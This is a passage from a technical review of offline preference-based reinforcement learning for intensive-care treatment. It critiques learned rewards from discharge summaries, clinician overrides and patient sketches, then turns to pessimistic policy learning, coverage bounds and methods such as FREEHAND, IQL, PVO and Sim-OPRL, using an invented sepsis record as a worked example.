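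The language model therefore seems to apply the scale about as well as another clinician would. But this kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing a 4 with a 5 counts a sixteenth as much as confusing a 1 with a 5. Large errors are hard to make when the summary shows whether the patient died. The clinicians also read the same summaries with the same scale, so their agreement isn't evidence that the summaries described the treatment fairly.

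Tan and colleagues compared the learned reward with three that researchers wrote by hand. The mortality reward depends only on survival. The SOFA-lactate reward uses organ failure and a blood marker of poor circulation, and the NEWS2 reward uses an early-warning score based on vital signs. Both also count survival at the end. The table gives the rank correlation between each stay's total reward and the patient's outcome.

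| Reward | Death | Days without organ support | Time until shock resolved | Fluid given | Vasopressor given | Discharge destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | −0.57 | 0.48 | −0.22 | −0.18 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Mortality | −0.64 | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| SOFA-lactate | −0.63 | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| NEWS2 | −0.48 | 0.22 | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.17 | 0.41 |

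CN-PR has the strongest correlation in every column except death, and the correlations drop to nearly zero when the scores are shuffled among patients. The summaries contain information about recovery that survival alone leaves out.

Some of the lead, though, comes from how the scores were made. The language model was given each patient's destination after discharge, along with instructions for interpreting a discharge home or to a hospice, so the correlation of 0.59 is partly between the destination and itself. The vasopressor dose is also one of the reward model's inputs.

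The scale separates deaths from survivors, since every death scores 1 or 2 and every survivor scores 3 or more. About 15% of the patients died. At that death rate, a reward with no ties that ranked every death below every survivor would have a correlation of about −0.62 with death. CN-PR's correlation is close to that, at −0.57, so much of what it learned is probably which patients survived. Its main contribution is to grade the survivors, whom the mortality reward treats alike.

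### Disagreement with a policy as evidence

Tan and colleagues next used the same algorithm to train a policy on each reward. Scoring each policy with its own reward would have been circular, so they tested whether patients did better when their doctors acted as the policy would have. For each patient, they averaged the distance between the policy's dose levels and the doctors'. They then regressed outcomes on that distance, adjusting for age, other illnesses and several measures of initial severity.

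A one-standard-deviation increase in distance from the CN-PR policy was associated with 0.84 fewer days without organ support in the first week, 7.8 more hours until shock resolved and 62% higher odds of death. For the mortality-reward policy, the same increase was associated with 0.62 fewer days, 5.1 more hours and 65% higher odds.

This is weaker evidence for the CN-PR policy than it appears, because the same kind of analysis can make useless policies look good. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) plotted sepsis mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose a learned policy recommended. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. The plots for a policy that picks doses at random and one that never treats anybody had the same shape, and for vasopressors all three plots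 were indistinguishable.

If a policy never treats anybody, the distance between a patient's treatment and that policy is the dose the patient received. Sicker patients receive higher doses, so the patients treated most like the policy tend to be less sick. This makes any policy that tends towards low doses look better. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026), agreement with one of two learned policies was associated with lower mortality, and that policy tended to prescribe lower doses than the other.

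Tan and colleagues' adjustment for initial severity should reduce this problem but can't remove it, because the distance covers up to 72 hours, during which patients get better or worse and doctors change the dose in response. The results for their random policy suggest that a problem remains. Patients whose treatment was further from that policy had 0.21 more days without organ support and 4.2 fewer hours of shock. Both results were statistically significant, although Tan and colleagues call the policy's associations weak or inconsistent.

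Random doses reflect no medical knowledge, so differences among the patients must explain the result. A dose chosen at random from five levels is on average 2 levels from no treatment and 1.2 levels from the middle dose. Most doses in the record were low, so the patients whose doses differed most from the random policy's were mainly those who received little or no treatment, and they were probably less ill.

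The results held up fairly well in a second hospital. Tan and colleagues trained another reward model on the variables that the American records share with a database of 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, then applied it unchanged to the Amsterdam patients. Its correlation with days without organ support was 0.74, compared with 0.68 for the mortality reward. Its correlation with death was −0.69, compared with −0.76 for the mortality reward. Policies retrained on the Dutch records showed the same pattern, with 0.59 fewer days without organ support for each standard deviation of distance from the CN-PR policy.

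The reward therefore reflects more than one hospital's record-keeping. But doctors in Amsterdam presumably give sicker patients larger doses too, so the results there could reflect the same confounding as easily as a real benefit. Distance from the random policy was associated with higher mortality in Amsterdam, with a coefficient of 0.24, not far below the 0.31 for the NEWS2 policy. Tan and colleagues describe all these results as associations, not causal effects.

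### How severity gets into the labels

Confounding can also enter earlier, when the reward model learns from the labels. *medR* (2026), a study of reward design for intensive care, notes that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best treatment. CN-PR instructs the language model to score how well a case turned out in absolute terms, so a mild case with mediocre care can score 5 while a severe case with excellent care scores 2. The preference pair then favours the whole first trajectory, including the mediocre care.

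In the invented record of 1,000 patients, 82% of fluid cases and 59% of early-vasopressor cases had good courses, although vasopressors did better in both severity groups. If the good course in each pair is labeled as preferred and pairs with equal results are left out, fluids win 76% of the comparisons with vasopressors. A reward model that takes only the treatment as input would then give fluids a reward 1.13 higher.

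To remove the effect of severity, we can ask how often a good course would follow if all 1,000 patients received the same treatment. Three quarters of them are mild and one quarter severe, so the adjusted rates are:

$$\text{fluids: } 0.75 \times 0.88 + 0.25 \times 0.40 = 0.76$$

$$\text{early vasopressor: } 0.75 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.50 \approx 0.84$$

The order reverses. A reward model that also takes severity as an input gets the order right from the same labels. It scores the vasopressor 0.95 higher in mild cases and 0.41 higher in severe ones.

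*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives conditions under which labels determine differences in reward. The paper is about language models, but the conditions also apply to clinical records. Each label must be the judgement that the person would give of that particular pair. Nothing unrecorded may affect both which pairs people see and how they judge them, and every combination of interest must have some chance of appearing. In the invented record, only the high dose fails the last condition, because no severe patient received it.

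The second condition is the hard one because no statistical test can confirm it. Suppose the doctors could see that some of the severe patients were frail, but nobody recorded it. Early vasopressors require an intensive-care bed, and the doctors mostly kept those beds for patients who were not frail.

| Severe cases | Fluids | Good courses | Early vasopressor | Good courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
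| Frail | 60 | 15 (25%) | 30 | 6 (20%) |
| Not frail | 40 | 25 (62.5%) | 120 | 69 (57.5%) |
| All | 100 | 40 (40%) | 150 | 75 (50%) |

The bottom row matches the original record exactly, but fluids are now 5 points better for both frail and non-frail patients. A reward model that uses only severity as input still scores the vasopressor 0.41 higher than fluids, and more labels would make it more confident in that wrong answer.

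Severity must also be measured before the treatment. Blood pressure an hour after a vasopressor partly reflects the drug, so adjusting for it would hide some of the drug's effect.

Discharge summaries can worsen the problem of unrecorded factors, because they often contain facts that the rest of the record lacks. CN-PR's instructions list frailty as a sign that a death was expected, which favours a score of 2 over 1. Frailty isn't among the reward model's 48 variables, so the model has to attribute its effect on the score to something else, possibly the treatment.

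Hindsight can also distort preference labels taken from discharge summaries, because the writer knows how the stay ended and a death may look more inevitable afterwards than it did at the bedside. The writer may also belong to the team that chose the treatment. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a similar problem with people who write their own questions to a language model and then rate the answers. Medical experts ask about specialised topics and like technical answers, so we can't tell from their ratings what other people would want.

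### Overrides of a system's advice

When a clinician overrides a system's recommendation, the recommended action and the one taken concern the same patient at the same moment, so differences in severity between patients can't bias the preference label. Hindsight can't bias it either, because the clinician doesn't yet know the outcome.

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose using overrides as preference labels. They work at a company that manages chronic disease, and their framework has no published test so far. Their main argument is that overrides happen for five reasons, which call for different responses:

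- The clinician knows something about the patient that the system doesn't, so the record needs more information.
- The clinician has the same information and disagrees, so the reward model should change.
- The clinician agrees but lacks the time or staff to act, so the override should be ignored.
- A local rule requires something else, so the system should take account of the rule.
- The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to follow the advice, so the clinician needs support.

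Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, and a program has to infer the reason from patterns. If it treats all overrides as disagreement, it may stop recommending a good treatment that most clinicians find difficult. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*. Their remedy multiplies the gap in reward between the two actions by a weight that depends on the clinician's estimated skill $\kappa$, between 0 and 1:

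$$\beta(\kappa) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\kappa$$

The weight appears again in front of each term of the likelihood, so each answer's contribution to the ranking of the two actions depends on the square of its weight. Suppose 35 clinicians with a skill of 0.2 override the advice and 15 with a skill of 0.9 accept it. With $\beta_0 = 0.1$ and $\beta_1 = 1$, a skilled clinician counts about 11 times as much as an unskilled one, and the 15 acceptances easily outweigh the 35 overrides. With $\beta_0 = 2$, a skilled clinician counts only 1.7 times as much, and the overrides outweigh the acceptances, so the choice of constants can reverse the ranking.

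Estimating skill is also difficult, because the framework rates clinicians as skilled if the current reward model predicts their choices well. A clinician who rightly disagrees with a bad reward model is therefore rated as unskilled. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and propose checking the finished reward model against patients' outcomes. They also point out that this check reintroduces confounding, because clinicians may override the advice mainly for sicker patients.

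Acceptances can mislead too. A clinician who accepts 95% of all advice without much thought appears to support it strongly. Once the system stops giving a piece of advice, clinicians can no longer accept or override it, so a mistaken decision to drop it may never be discovered.

The biggest obstacle in intensive care is that clinicians can override advice only where a system already gives it. Their overrides could improve such a system but can't supply the labels to build the first one. Singh and colleagues also expect the best data to come from chronic disease care, where the same clinician sees the same patients for months, and consider one-off hospital alerts much less informative.

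### Rewards drawn by patients

In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), Emerson, James and colleagues describe PAINT, a method for people with type 1 diabetes. The patient looks at a graph of their past blood sugar and insulin doses and draws a line underneath it, high where things went as they wanted and low where they didn't. A reward model learns to predict the line's height at each moment by minimising the squared error, without using the Bradley-Terry formula.

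Sketches were chosen over comparisons because insulin acts over hours. A patient's preference for one day over another doesn't show which of the many doses made the difference, while a sketch marks when the difference arose. A sketch also gives the reward a fixed level, which comparisons can't do, but the patient has to use the scale consistently.

Emerson and colleagues generated the sketches for PAINT with formulas and tested the policies on three virtual patients in a diabetes simulator. No patient has drawn a sketch for it yet. Across three common goals, such as spending more time in the healthy range, PAINT's average risk score was 17% better than a standard insulin controller's. About 1,000 labelled readings, roughly two days of data, were enough to improve results on each goal.

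A harder test rewarded larger insulin doses in the two hours before meals. Time in the healthy range after meals rose from 33% to 44%, but the policy mostly gave the extra insulin after the meal. The recorded doses had varied much less before meals than after them, which Emerson and colleagues think left the policy with little to learn from. Even a clear label can fail when the data contain few examples of the preferred behavior.

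PAINT also worked well when 80% of the labels had their sign reversed, and its performance dropped significantly only when all of them were reversed. This is reassuring for safety but poor evidence that the policy follows the patient's preferences. With 80% reversed, the average label is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ times the original, so the reward model should learn roughly the opposite of what the patient wants. The good results must therefore come mostly from something else, probably PAINT's rule that the policy stay close to one already trained to be safe.

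*Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) uses questionnaires instead of sketches to estimate, at each stage of treatment, how a patient weighs a drug's benefits against its side effects. The answers can change as the illness does, and the patient doesn't have to judge any past treatment.

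## Learning a policy from a learned reward without exploration

A reward model trained on experts' labels can score every recorded step, and a program can then search for the policy with the highest total reward. Without a safeguard, this search tends to pick actions whose value it overestimates, because the data contains few records that would correct the estimate.

Where labels are scarce, some learned rewards are too high by chance, and the search for a policy favors the actions that have them. The same problem arises when a program chooses treatments from patient records. Suppose the records cover twenty rare treatments, each given to ten patients, and each treatment really works 80% of the time. Any one treatment has an 11% chance of working for all ten patients ($0.8^{10}$), so there is a 90% chance that at least one of the twenty did. A program that relies on the observed success rates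 will choose such a treatment and predict that it will always work.

The errors also build up over a sequence of decisions. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best actions from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. The maximum favours next actions whose values are overestimated, and the error carries back into the estimate for the previous step. If each maximum adds an error of 0.1, the estimate at the start of a stay of 18 four-hour steps is 1.8 too high. Offline training collects no new data that could correct this error.

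In *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset*, Qiu, Cui and colleagues (2026) avoid value estimates for this reason. They train the policy to distinguish successful recorded behaviour from recorded failures and from artificial behaviour outside the data. They report much better results than earlier methods on tasks with sparse rewards. But the method treats unfamiliar behaviour as failure by design, which is a strong assumption about a treatment that nobody has tried.

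### What the data cover

The usual measure of coverage, which also limits the data term in Yang and colleagues' bound, is the *concentrability coefficient*:

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

It divides how often policy $\pi$ would produce a state and action by how often the data contain them. The invented record of 1,000 patients gives these values:

| Policy | Ratio, mild cases | Ratio, severe cases | $C$ |
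|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids if mild, early vasopressor if severe | 750/700 = 1.1 | 250/150 = 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Fluids for everyone | 750/700 = 1.1 | 250/100 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Early vasopressor for everyone | 750/40 = 18.8 | 250/150 = 1.7 | 18.8 |
| High dose for everyone | 750/10 = 75 | infinite | infinite |

Error bounds typically grow with the square root of $C$ and shrink with the square root of the number of records. By that rule, evaluating "early vasopressor for everyone" to a given precision takes about 11 times as many records as evaluating the policy in the first row.

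This ratio can be too strict for a learned reward, because a reward model can carry information from one case to another. Zhan and colleagues therefore use a coefficient that depends on which rewards the model can represent. Let $e_r$ be the error that a candidate reward $r$ makes about the difference between two trajectories. Then

$$C_r = \sup_{r} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{target, reference}}[\,e_r\,]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled pairs}}[\,e_r^2\,]}}$$

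or zero if that is negative. The numerator compares the target policy's trajectories with a reference set, and the denominator covers the kind of pairs that experts labelled. A large $C_r$ means that some reward can look nearly right on the labelled pairs and still be badly wrong about the target policy.

If the reward model adds the effects of severity and treatment, $C_r$ is finite for the high dose even though no severe patient received it. Simpler reward models improve the coefficient by making stronger medical assumptions, in this case that a treatment changes the reward by the same amount at every severity.

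### Planning for the worst plausible case

Pessimism lowers each estimate, by more where there are fewer records. In the invented record, the severity-adjusted success rates were 0.76 for fluids and 0.84 for the early vasopressor. The high dose worked for all ten mild patients who received it, so a model that extrapolates this result to severe patients estimates its success rate at 1.00. An illustrative penalty is $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of patients who received the treatment, which is about two standard errors when the success rate is near 50%.

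| Treatment | Patients | Estimate | Penalty | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids | 800 | 0.760 | 0.035 | 0.725 |
| Early vasopressor | 190 | 0.838 | 0.073 | 0.765 |
| High-dose vasopressor | 10 | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.684 |

The choice moves from the high dose to the early vasopressor, but this depends on the size of the penalty. If we multiply each penalty by the same factor, the high dose still ranks first for factors below 0.67, and fluids rank first for factors above 2.08. The treatment here therefore depends on how cautious someone decides to be.

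For sequences of decisions and learned rewards, Zhan and colleagues propose an algorithm called FREEHAND:

1. Fit the reward that makes the labels most probable.
2. Keep every other reward whose log-likelihood is within a fixed slack of the best one.
3. Do the same with models of what follows each action.
4. For every policy, find the remaining reward and dynamics that make it look worst, and choose the policy with the best worst case.

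As a formula, with $J$ for the value of a policy:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r \in \mathcal{R},\, P \in \mathcal{P}} \Big( J(\pi; r, P) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)] \Big)$$

The second term is the average reward of the reference trajectories, which the formula needs because labels only determine differences in reward.

In the earlier example, seven of ten experts prefer the first of two segments, and the best-fitting gap in reward is 0.85. With a slack of 1, every gap from −0.08 to 1.91 remains plausible, so a pessimistic planner can't assume the first segment is better. If 70 of 100 experts prefer it, the plausible gaps run from 0.54 to 1.16, and the first segment is better even in the worst case. No label covers the high dose in severe patients, so its worst-case reward is as low as the model allows.

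### What Zhan and colleagues prove

FREEHAND's policy competes with any policy that the data cover. With high probability, its value falls short of a chosen target policy's by at most the following amount, up to constants:

$$C_r\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{G}_r|}{N}} \;+\; H\, r_{\max}\, C_P\, \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{G}_P|}{N}}$$

The first term is the error from the reward, and the second is the error from the dynamics. $N$ is the number of labelled pairs, $H$ the number of steps, and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible total reward. The logarithms measure how varied the candidate rewards and dynamics are, and $C_P$ is the coverage coefficient for the dynamics. Quadrupling the data halves the bound.

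The only coverage that appears in the bound is coverage of the target policy. The record can therefore lack most treatments in most situations, provided it contains what one good policy would do. If the target is the logged behaviour and the reference set comes from the same data, $C_r$ is zero. When the dynamics are also known, the learned policy is at least as good as the average of the reference data. This guarantee is probably the most attractive part of the result for a hospital, because it means the learned policy is no worse than the hospital's doctors by the experts' own standards.

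The factor $\kappa$ grows quickly when experts are nearly unanimous, because a pair on which 99.8% of experts agree reveals very little about the size of the gap in total reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, $\kappa$ is about 22 if total rewards can differ by at most 3, and about 405 if they can differ by up to 6. Since the number of labels required grows with $\kappa^2$, doubling the range from 3 to 6 multiplies that number by more than 300 in the worst case.

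The proof assumes that the labels follow a known function of the difference in total reward and that the compared trajectories are independent random draws. It also assumes that the true reward and dynamics are among the candidates. If experts judge regret instead of total reward, the first assumption fails.

Confounding violates the assumption about dynamics, and pessimism does not correct for it. In the version of the record with unrecorded frailty, fluids were actually 5 points better for severe patients. With a $1/\sqrt{n}$ penalty, the low estimates are 0.42 for the vasopressor and 0.30 for fluids, so pessimism wrongly chooses the vasopressor. Ten times as many records would shrink the penalties and make the vasopressor look even safer.

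### Why whole trajectories are harder to cover

When a program observes the reward at every step, it can learn about each step separately and combine pieces of different patients' care. A comparison between trajectories only gives information about their total rewards, so errors in the learned rewards of individual steps can cancel in every recorded trajectory and then add up in a new one.

Suppose half the patients in a dataset received a vasopressor in the first hour and fluids in the second, and the other half received them in the opposite order. Experts consider the two courses equally good. A new policy would give the vasopressor in both hours. In each hour, half the recorded patients received a vasopressor, so the per-step coefficient is only 2. But the labels are consistent with a reward under which two hours of vasopressor is the best course, and also with one under which it is the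 worst. More comparisons won't show which reward is correct, because every recorded course contains one hour of each treatment.

Zhan and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. In some cases with adequate per-step coverage, no algorithm can get close to the best policy from comparisons of trajectories, even with unlimited labels and a reward known to be a sum over steps. The data have to cover whole trajectories, and the coverage coefficient for trajectories of $H$ steps can be as large as $C^H$ when the per-step coefficient is $C$. If doctors make the new policy's choice half the time at each of 18 steps, the ratio per step is 2 and the ratio per trajectory can be $2^{18}$, or about 262,000. The American sepsis record behind CN-PR has 25,370 stays, so we would expect about 0.1 of a stay to match the new policy at every step.

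These are worst cases. In an experiment by Shin and colleagues, a ball learned to circle an arena even though no segment showed a full circuit, presumably because a simple reward explained all the labels. Shorter segments also help by reducing $H$, but they again raise the question of whether experts judge a segment by what happens after it ends. Pace and colleagues avoid depending on reward coverage by asking experts about trajectories generated by a learned model.

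Another option is to have experts compare two actions in the same state. Zhan and colleagues show that the data then need to cover only states and actions, not whole trajectories. This result requires the experts' labels to depend on how much reward the best policy could still collect after each action. The best action must also rarely be almost tied with the next best, since small errors could reverse a close choice. When a clinician overrides a system's advice, the override is roughly a comparison of this kind. But a clinician comparing two doses has to predict what will happen after each one, and the guarantee assumes these predictions are correct apart from random error.

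### Methods that stay close to the record

The last step of FREEHAND is computationally hard in general because it searches over policies, rewards and dynamics together. Practical methods use simpler forms of caution. The most common approach is to fit a reward model, use it to score the data, and then run an existing offline algorithm on that data.

*Conservative Q-learning* adds a penalty that lowers estimated values, especially high ones, and raises them again for recorded actions. If an action has a high estimate but was never recorded, the penalty only lowers its estimate.

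*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) never evaluates an action that is missing from the record. It fits the value $V$ of a state to the estimated values of the recorded actions, using a lopsided squared error:

$$L = \big|\,\tau - \mathbf{1}[Q < V]\,\big|\,(Q - V)^2$$

The indicator is 1 if $Q$ is below $V$ and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.7$, an action gets weight 0.7 if its $Q$ is above $V$ and 0.3 if it is below, so $V$ ends up somewhat above the average $Q$. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, each weighted by $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$.

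Among the mild patients in the invented record, the average success rate is 0.885 and $V$ is 0.891. With $\beta = 10$, the policy gives fluids 86% of the time, an early vasopressor 10% and the high dose 4%, compared with 93%, 5% and 1% for the doctors. The policy departs only modestly from common practice, but the high dose's share triples on evidence from ten patients, because the weights depend on the estimated value and not on how many records support it.

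Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, skip the reward model. They argue that a single number per step loses information, and that a policy can exploit mistakes in a reward it had no part in learning. In their method, OPPO, an encoder turns each trajectory into a list of numbers $z$, and a policy learns to reproduce the trajectory from its $z$. The labels are used to find a point $z^*$ that lies closer to preferred trajectories ($z^+$) than to rejected ones ($z^-$), by minimising

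$$\max\big(\lVert z^* - z^+\rVert - \lVert z^* - z^-\rVert + m,\ 0\big)$$

with a fixed margin $m$. The labels also train the encoder. At the end, the policy acts as if it had to reproduce the trajectory at $z^*$.

On nine datasets of simulated walking robots, OPPO scores a total of 717.7, compared with 683.0 for a similar policy with a learned reward and 714.5 for one with the true reward. With human labels, OPPO scores 382.2 on four walking datasets, compared with 334.9 for IQL with a learned reward.

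However, the 717.7 depends on a large number of labels, and no hospital is going to collect 50,000 expert comparisons. For the hopping robot, the score across three datasets falls from 283.1 with 50,000 labels to 254.2 with 1,000 and 250.9 with 500. Kang and colleagues call this robust, but on the dataset with the most varied behaviour the score falls from 88.9 to 60.4 with 1,000 labels.

OPPO also seems risky for medicine. The code $z$ summarises a whole trajectory, including its outcome, so trajectories that ended well by luck can pull $z^*$ towards them. The policy may then imitate risky choices that happened to succeed.

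### Tractable versions of pessimism

Several recent methods are designed to keep a guarantee like FREEHAND's while being practical to compute. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced APPO, which alternates between two updates. One finds a value function that gives the policy's actions the lowest possible value relative to the recorded ones while still roughly fitting the learned reward. The other improves the policy according to that value function. A single setting controls how pessimistic the method is.

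In two robot-arm tasks, APPO beat a policy trained on the true reward. But that policy was trained with IQL, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm.

Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, who also developed APPO, now propose a method called PVO. Ordinary Q-learning fits the learned reward step by step, although the labels only support differences between totals. PVO fits those differences directly. Any value function implies a reward for each step, $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$, where $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. PVO adds up the implied rewards over two segments and minimises

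$$\Big( \big[R_Q(\tau_1) - R_Q(\tau_2)\big] - \big[\hat{R}(\tau_1) - \hat{R}(\tau_2)\big] \Big)^2$$

where $R_Q$ is the implied total and $\hat{R}$ is the total from the reward model. If the reward model gives two segments 3 and 1, implied totals of 5 and 3 have no loss, while 5 and 4 have a loss of 1. Kang and Oh suspect that this helps by spreading errors in the reward over a segment, where step-by-step learning would amplify them.

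The guarantee for PVO needs more coverage than FREEHAND's. The data must cover every policy that the candidate value functions could produce, not just one good policy. If one of those policies gives the high dose to severe patients, the invented record can fail this condition. The proof also concerns a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value, but the experiments use IQL's asymmetric loss and weighted imitation, so they don't test the algorithm that the guarantee describes.

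Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, stay closer to FREEHAND. Their method, MCP, replaces the fixed set of plausible models with a penalty:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r,\,P}\ \ J(\pi; r, P) - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r] + \lambda_1 E_1(r) + \lambda_2 E_2(P)$$

$E_1$ measures how far a candidate reward departs from the best-fitting one on the labelled pairs, and $E_2$ does the same for the dynamics. The program repeatedly searches for models that give the current policy a low value without departing too far from the best fit, then improves the policy against them. Wang and Zhou prove that the resulting policy competes with any policy the data covers. But their bound includes a term for how far the policies visited during training depart from the data, so it isn't quite enough for the data to cover only the target policy.

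Both 2026 papers use the same eight simulated robot-arm tasks, with 500 or 1,000 labels. In Kang and Oh's experiments, a program made the labels by comparing the true rewards of 25-step segments. The table gives success rates in percent. The first three columns each show one task with 1,000 labels, and the last shows the average across all eight tasks and both label counts. The MCP figures come from Wang and Zhou, and the rest from Kang and Oh.

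| Method | Sweeping | Turning a dial | Pressing a button behind a wall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, then IQL | 98.8 | 77.3 | 22.5 | 56.3 |
| APPO | 17.4 | 81.4 | 63.0 | 55.0 |
| PVO | 94.1 | 84.3 | 48.2 | 67.6 |
| MCP | 20.8 | 48.4 | 69.7 | 51.2 |

PVO has the best average and avoids the very low scores that the other methods get on some tasks. It also leads on a second dataset, which mixes expert, random and off-task behaviour, with 70.5% against 62.8% for IQL and 24.2% for APPO. APPO's average falls by more than half between the two datasets, so a good result on one dataset may be a poor guide to results on another.

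Wang and Zhou emphasise that MCP has the best average rank among the methods they compare, which don't include PVO. An average rank doesn't show how badly a method fails on a particular task. On sweeping with 1,000 labels, MCP succeeds 21% of the time, compared with 88% for a learned reward followed by IQL, a result they quote from an earlier paper. The quoted results for that method average 50.0% over all tasks, about 6 points below Kang and Oh's figure for essentially the same method, so differences of a few points between methods mean little.

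In one experiment, Wang and Zhou set a penalty weight to zero, and the policy then makes little progress. They take this as evidence that the penalties prevent over-optimism, but the failure looks more like excessive pessimism. In the formula, a weight of zero lets the search pick any reward or dynamics that makes the policy look bad, regardless of the data.

The amount of pessimism also has to be chosen. In the drawer-opening task, MCP succeeds 95% of the time with $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, 99% with 1 and 86% with 10. The best settings are different for a second task, and on both tasks the result in the main comparison matches that of the best setting tried. Researchers with a simulator can find such settings by running the policy and counting successes, but a hospital can't. It would therefore probably get worse results than the benchmarks show for the same methods.

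### Setting the weights at the time of use

Each of these policies is trained for one fixed weighting of goals. If a hospital runs short of beds, its doctors may want to give more weight to shortening stays, and the policy would need retraining.

Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, train policies that take the reward weights as an input. They use MIMIC-IV, a public database of American hospital records, and two rewards, one for survival ($R_1$) and one for a short stay ($R_2$). A clinician can change the weights in a combined reward such as $0.7R_1 + 0.3R_2$ without retraining the policy. However, someone has to define both rewards and choose the numerical weights instead of learning the preferences from comparisons, and preference labels were meant to avoid that task.

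Their favoured method, PEDA DT, predicts actions from the patient's history and the chosen weights. They compare it with policies trained on equal weights, using past records to estimate performance in two ways. Weighted importance sampling gives more influence to stays that the new policy would have been likely to produce, and fitted Q evaluation learns a value function for the new policy.

The two estimates differ widely. With all the weight on survival, importance sampling gives PEDA DT a score of 0.913 (confidence interval 0.62 wide) and a policy that imitates the clinicians 0.045 (0.82 wide). Fitted Q evaluation gives both 0.529, and gives a Q-learning policy without the conservative penalty 0.574. It ranks that policy above PEDA DT whenever survival has a weight of 0.8 or more.

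Bansal and Sharma conclude that flexible policies are promising. The idea is useful, but by one of their measures, a fixed policy trained on equal weights does better when survival matters most. Flexible policies also make coverage harder to achieve, because each setting of the weights may call for different treatments and the recorded data must include all of them.

### A better treatment that never gets chosen

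Pessimism can't tell a bad treatment from a rare one. In the invented record, we can apply the $1/\sqrt{n}$ penalty separately to mild and severe patients:

| Treatment | Low estimate, mild cases | Low estimate, severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fluids | 0.88 − 0.04 = 0.84 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Early vasopressor | 0.95 − 0.16 = 0.79 | 0.50 − 0.08 = 0.42 |
| High-dose vasopressor | 1.00 − 0.32 = 0.68 | no records |

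The pessimistic policy gives fluids in mild cases and the early vasopressor in severe ones. Doctors already chose these treatments most often for each group, so training has only made usual practice more consistent. Staying close to the recorded treatments can also make a policy behave well when its reward is wrong.

If the estimates are right, 7 in every 100 patients with mild cases miss out on a good course of treatment under this policy. The caution is defensible, since a treatment no better than fluids would work for at least 38 of 40 patients about 13% of the time. But the penalty would make the policy avoid the vasopressor even if it really were better.

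If doctors kept treating patients as before and the success rates held, the choice for mild patients would switch from fluids to an early vasopressor once the record reached about 2,950 patients. If the hospital adopted the pessimistic policy instead, every new mild patient would receive fluids, and the record would still include only 40 mild patients who had received an early vasopressor.

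## Asking experts to compare trajectories from a learned model

An expert can judge a course of treatment that no patient has received, given a description of how it would go. Pace and colleagues use this in their method, Sim-OPRL, so that the expert isn't limited to comparing recorded pairs. They fit a dynamics model to the logged data and use it to generate trajectories for new policies. The expert then compares these trajectories.

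Sim-OPRL uses only recorded data and the expert's answers. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) had already used a learned model to generate comparisons, but its method still collects some data by acting in the environment. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from recorded expert demonstrations and then gathers preferences online.

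### How Sim-OPRL chooses its questions

1. Fit several dynamics models to the record, each on a different random sample of it. Pace and colleagues used five.
2. Fit several reward models, again five, to the labels collected so far.
3. For each reward model, train the policy that would be best if that reward were correct. The training takes place inside the learned dynamics, with a penalty wherever the dynamics models disagree.
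4. Generate ten trajectories with each policy. From these, pick the pair, produced by two different policies, on which the reward models disagree most about the expert's answer.
5. Show the pair to the expert, add the label and refit the reward models. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget of questions runs out.
6. Train the final policy on the average learned reward, with penalties for disagreement about the reward and about the dynamics.

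The disagreement in step 4 is the largest gap between any two reward models' predictions:

$$u(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \max_{i,j}\ \big| P_i(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) - P_j(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) \big|$$

Suppose one plausible reward counts only lasting harm, while another also counts days in intensive care. For mild sepsis, the first might favour an early vasopressor and the second fluids. Sim-OPRL simulates a patient under each policy. One recovers fully after four days in intensive care, and the other recovers on an ordinary ward with slight kidney damage. If one reward model gives the first patient a total reward 2 higher than the second patient's, it predicts that 88% of experts will prefer the first patient's course. If the other model gives the first patient a total 1 lower, it predicts 27%. The models disagree by 61 percentage points, so the expert's answer will be strong evidence against one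 of them and its policy.

Like Yang and colleagues' value-based rule, Sim-OPRL avoids asking experts about treatments that wouldn't be recommended under either reward, but the pairs of trajectories it shows them don't have to come from the recorded data.

### Optimism about rewards, pessimism about dynamics

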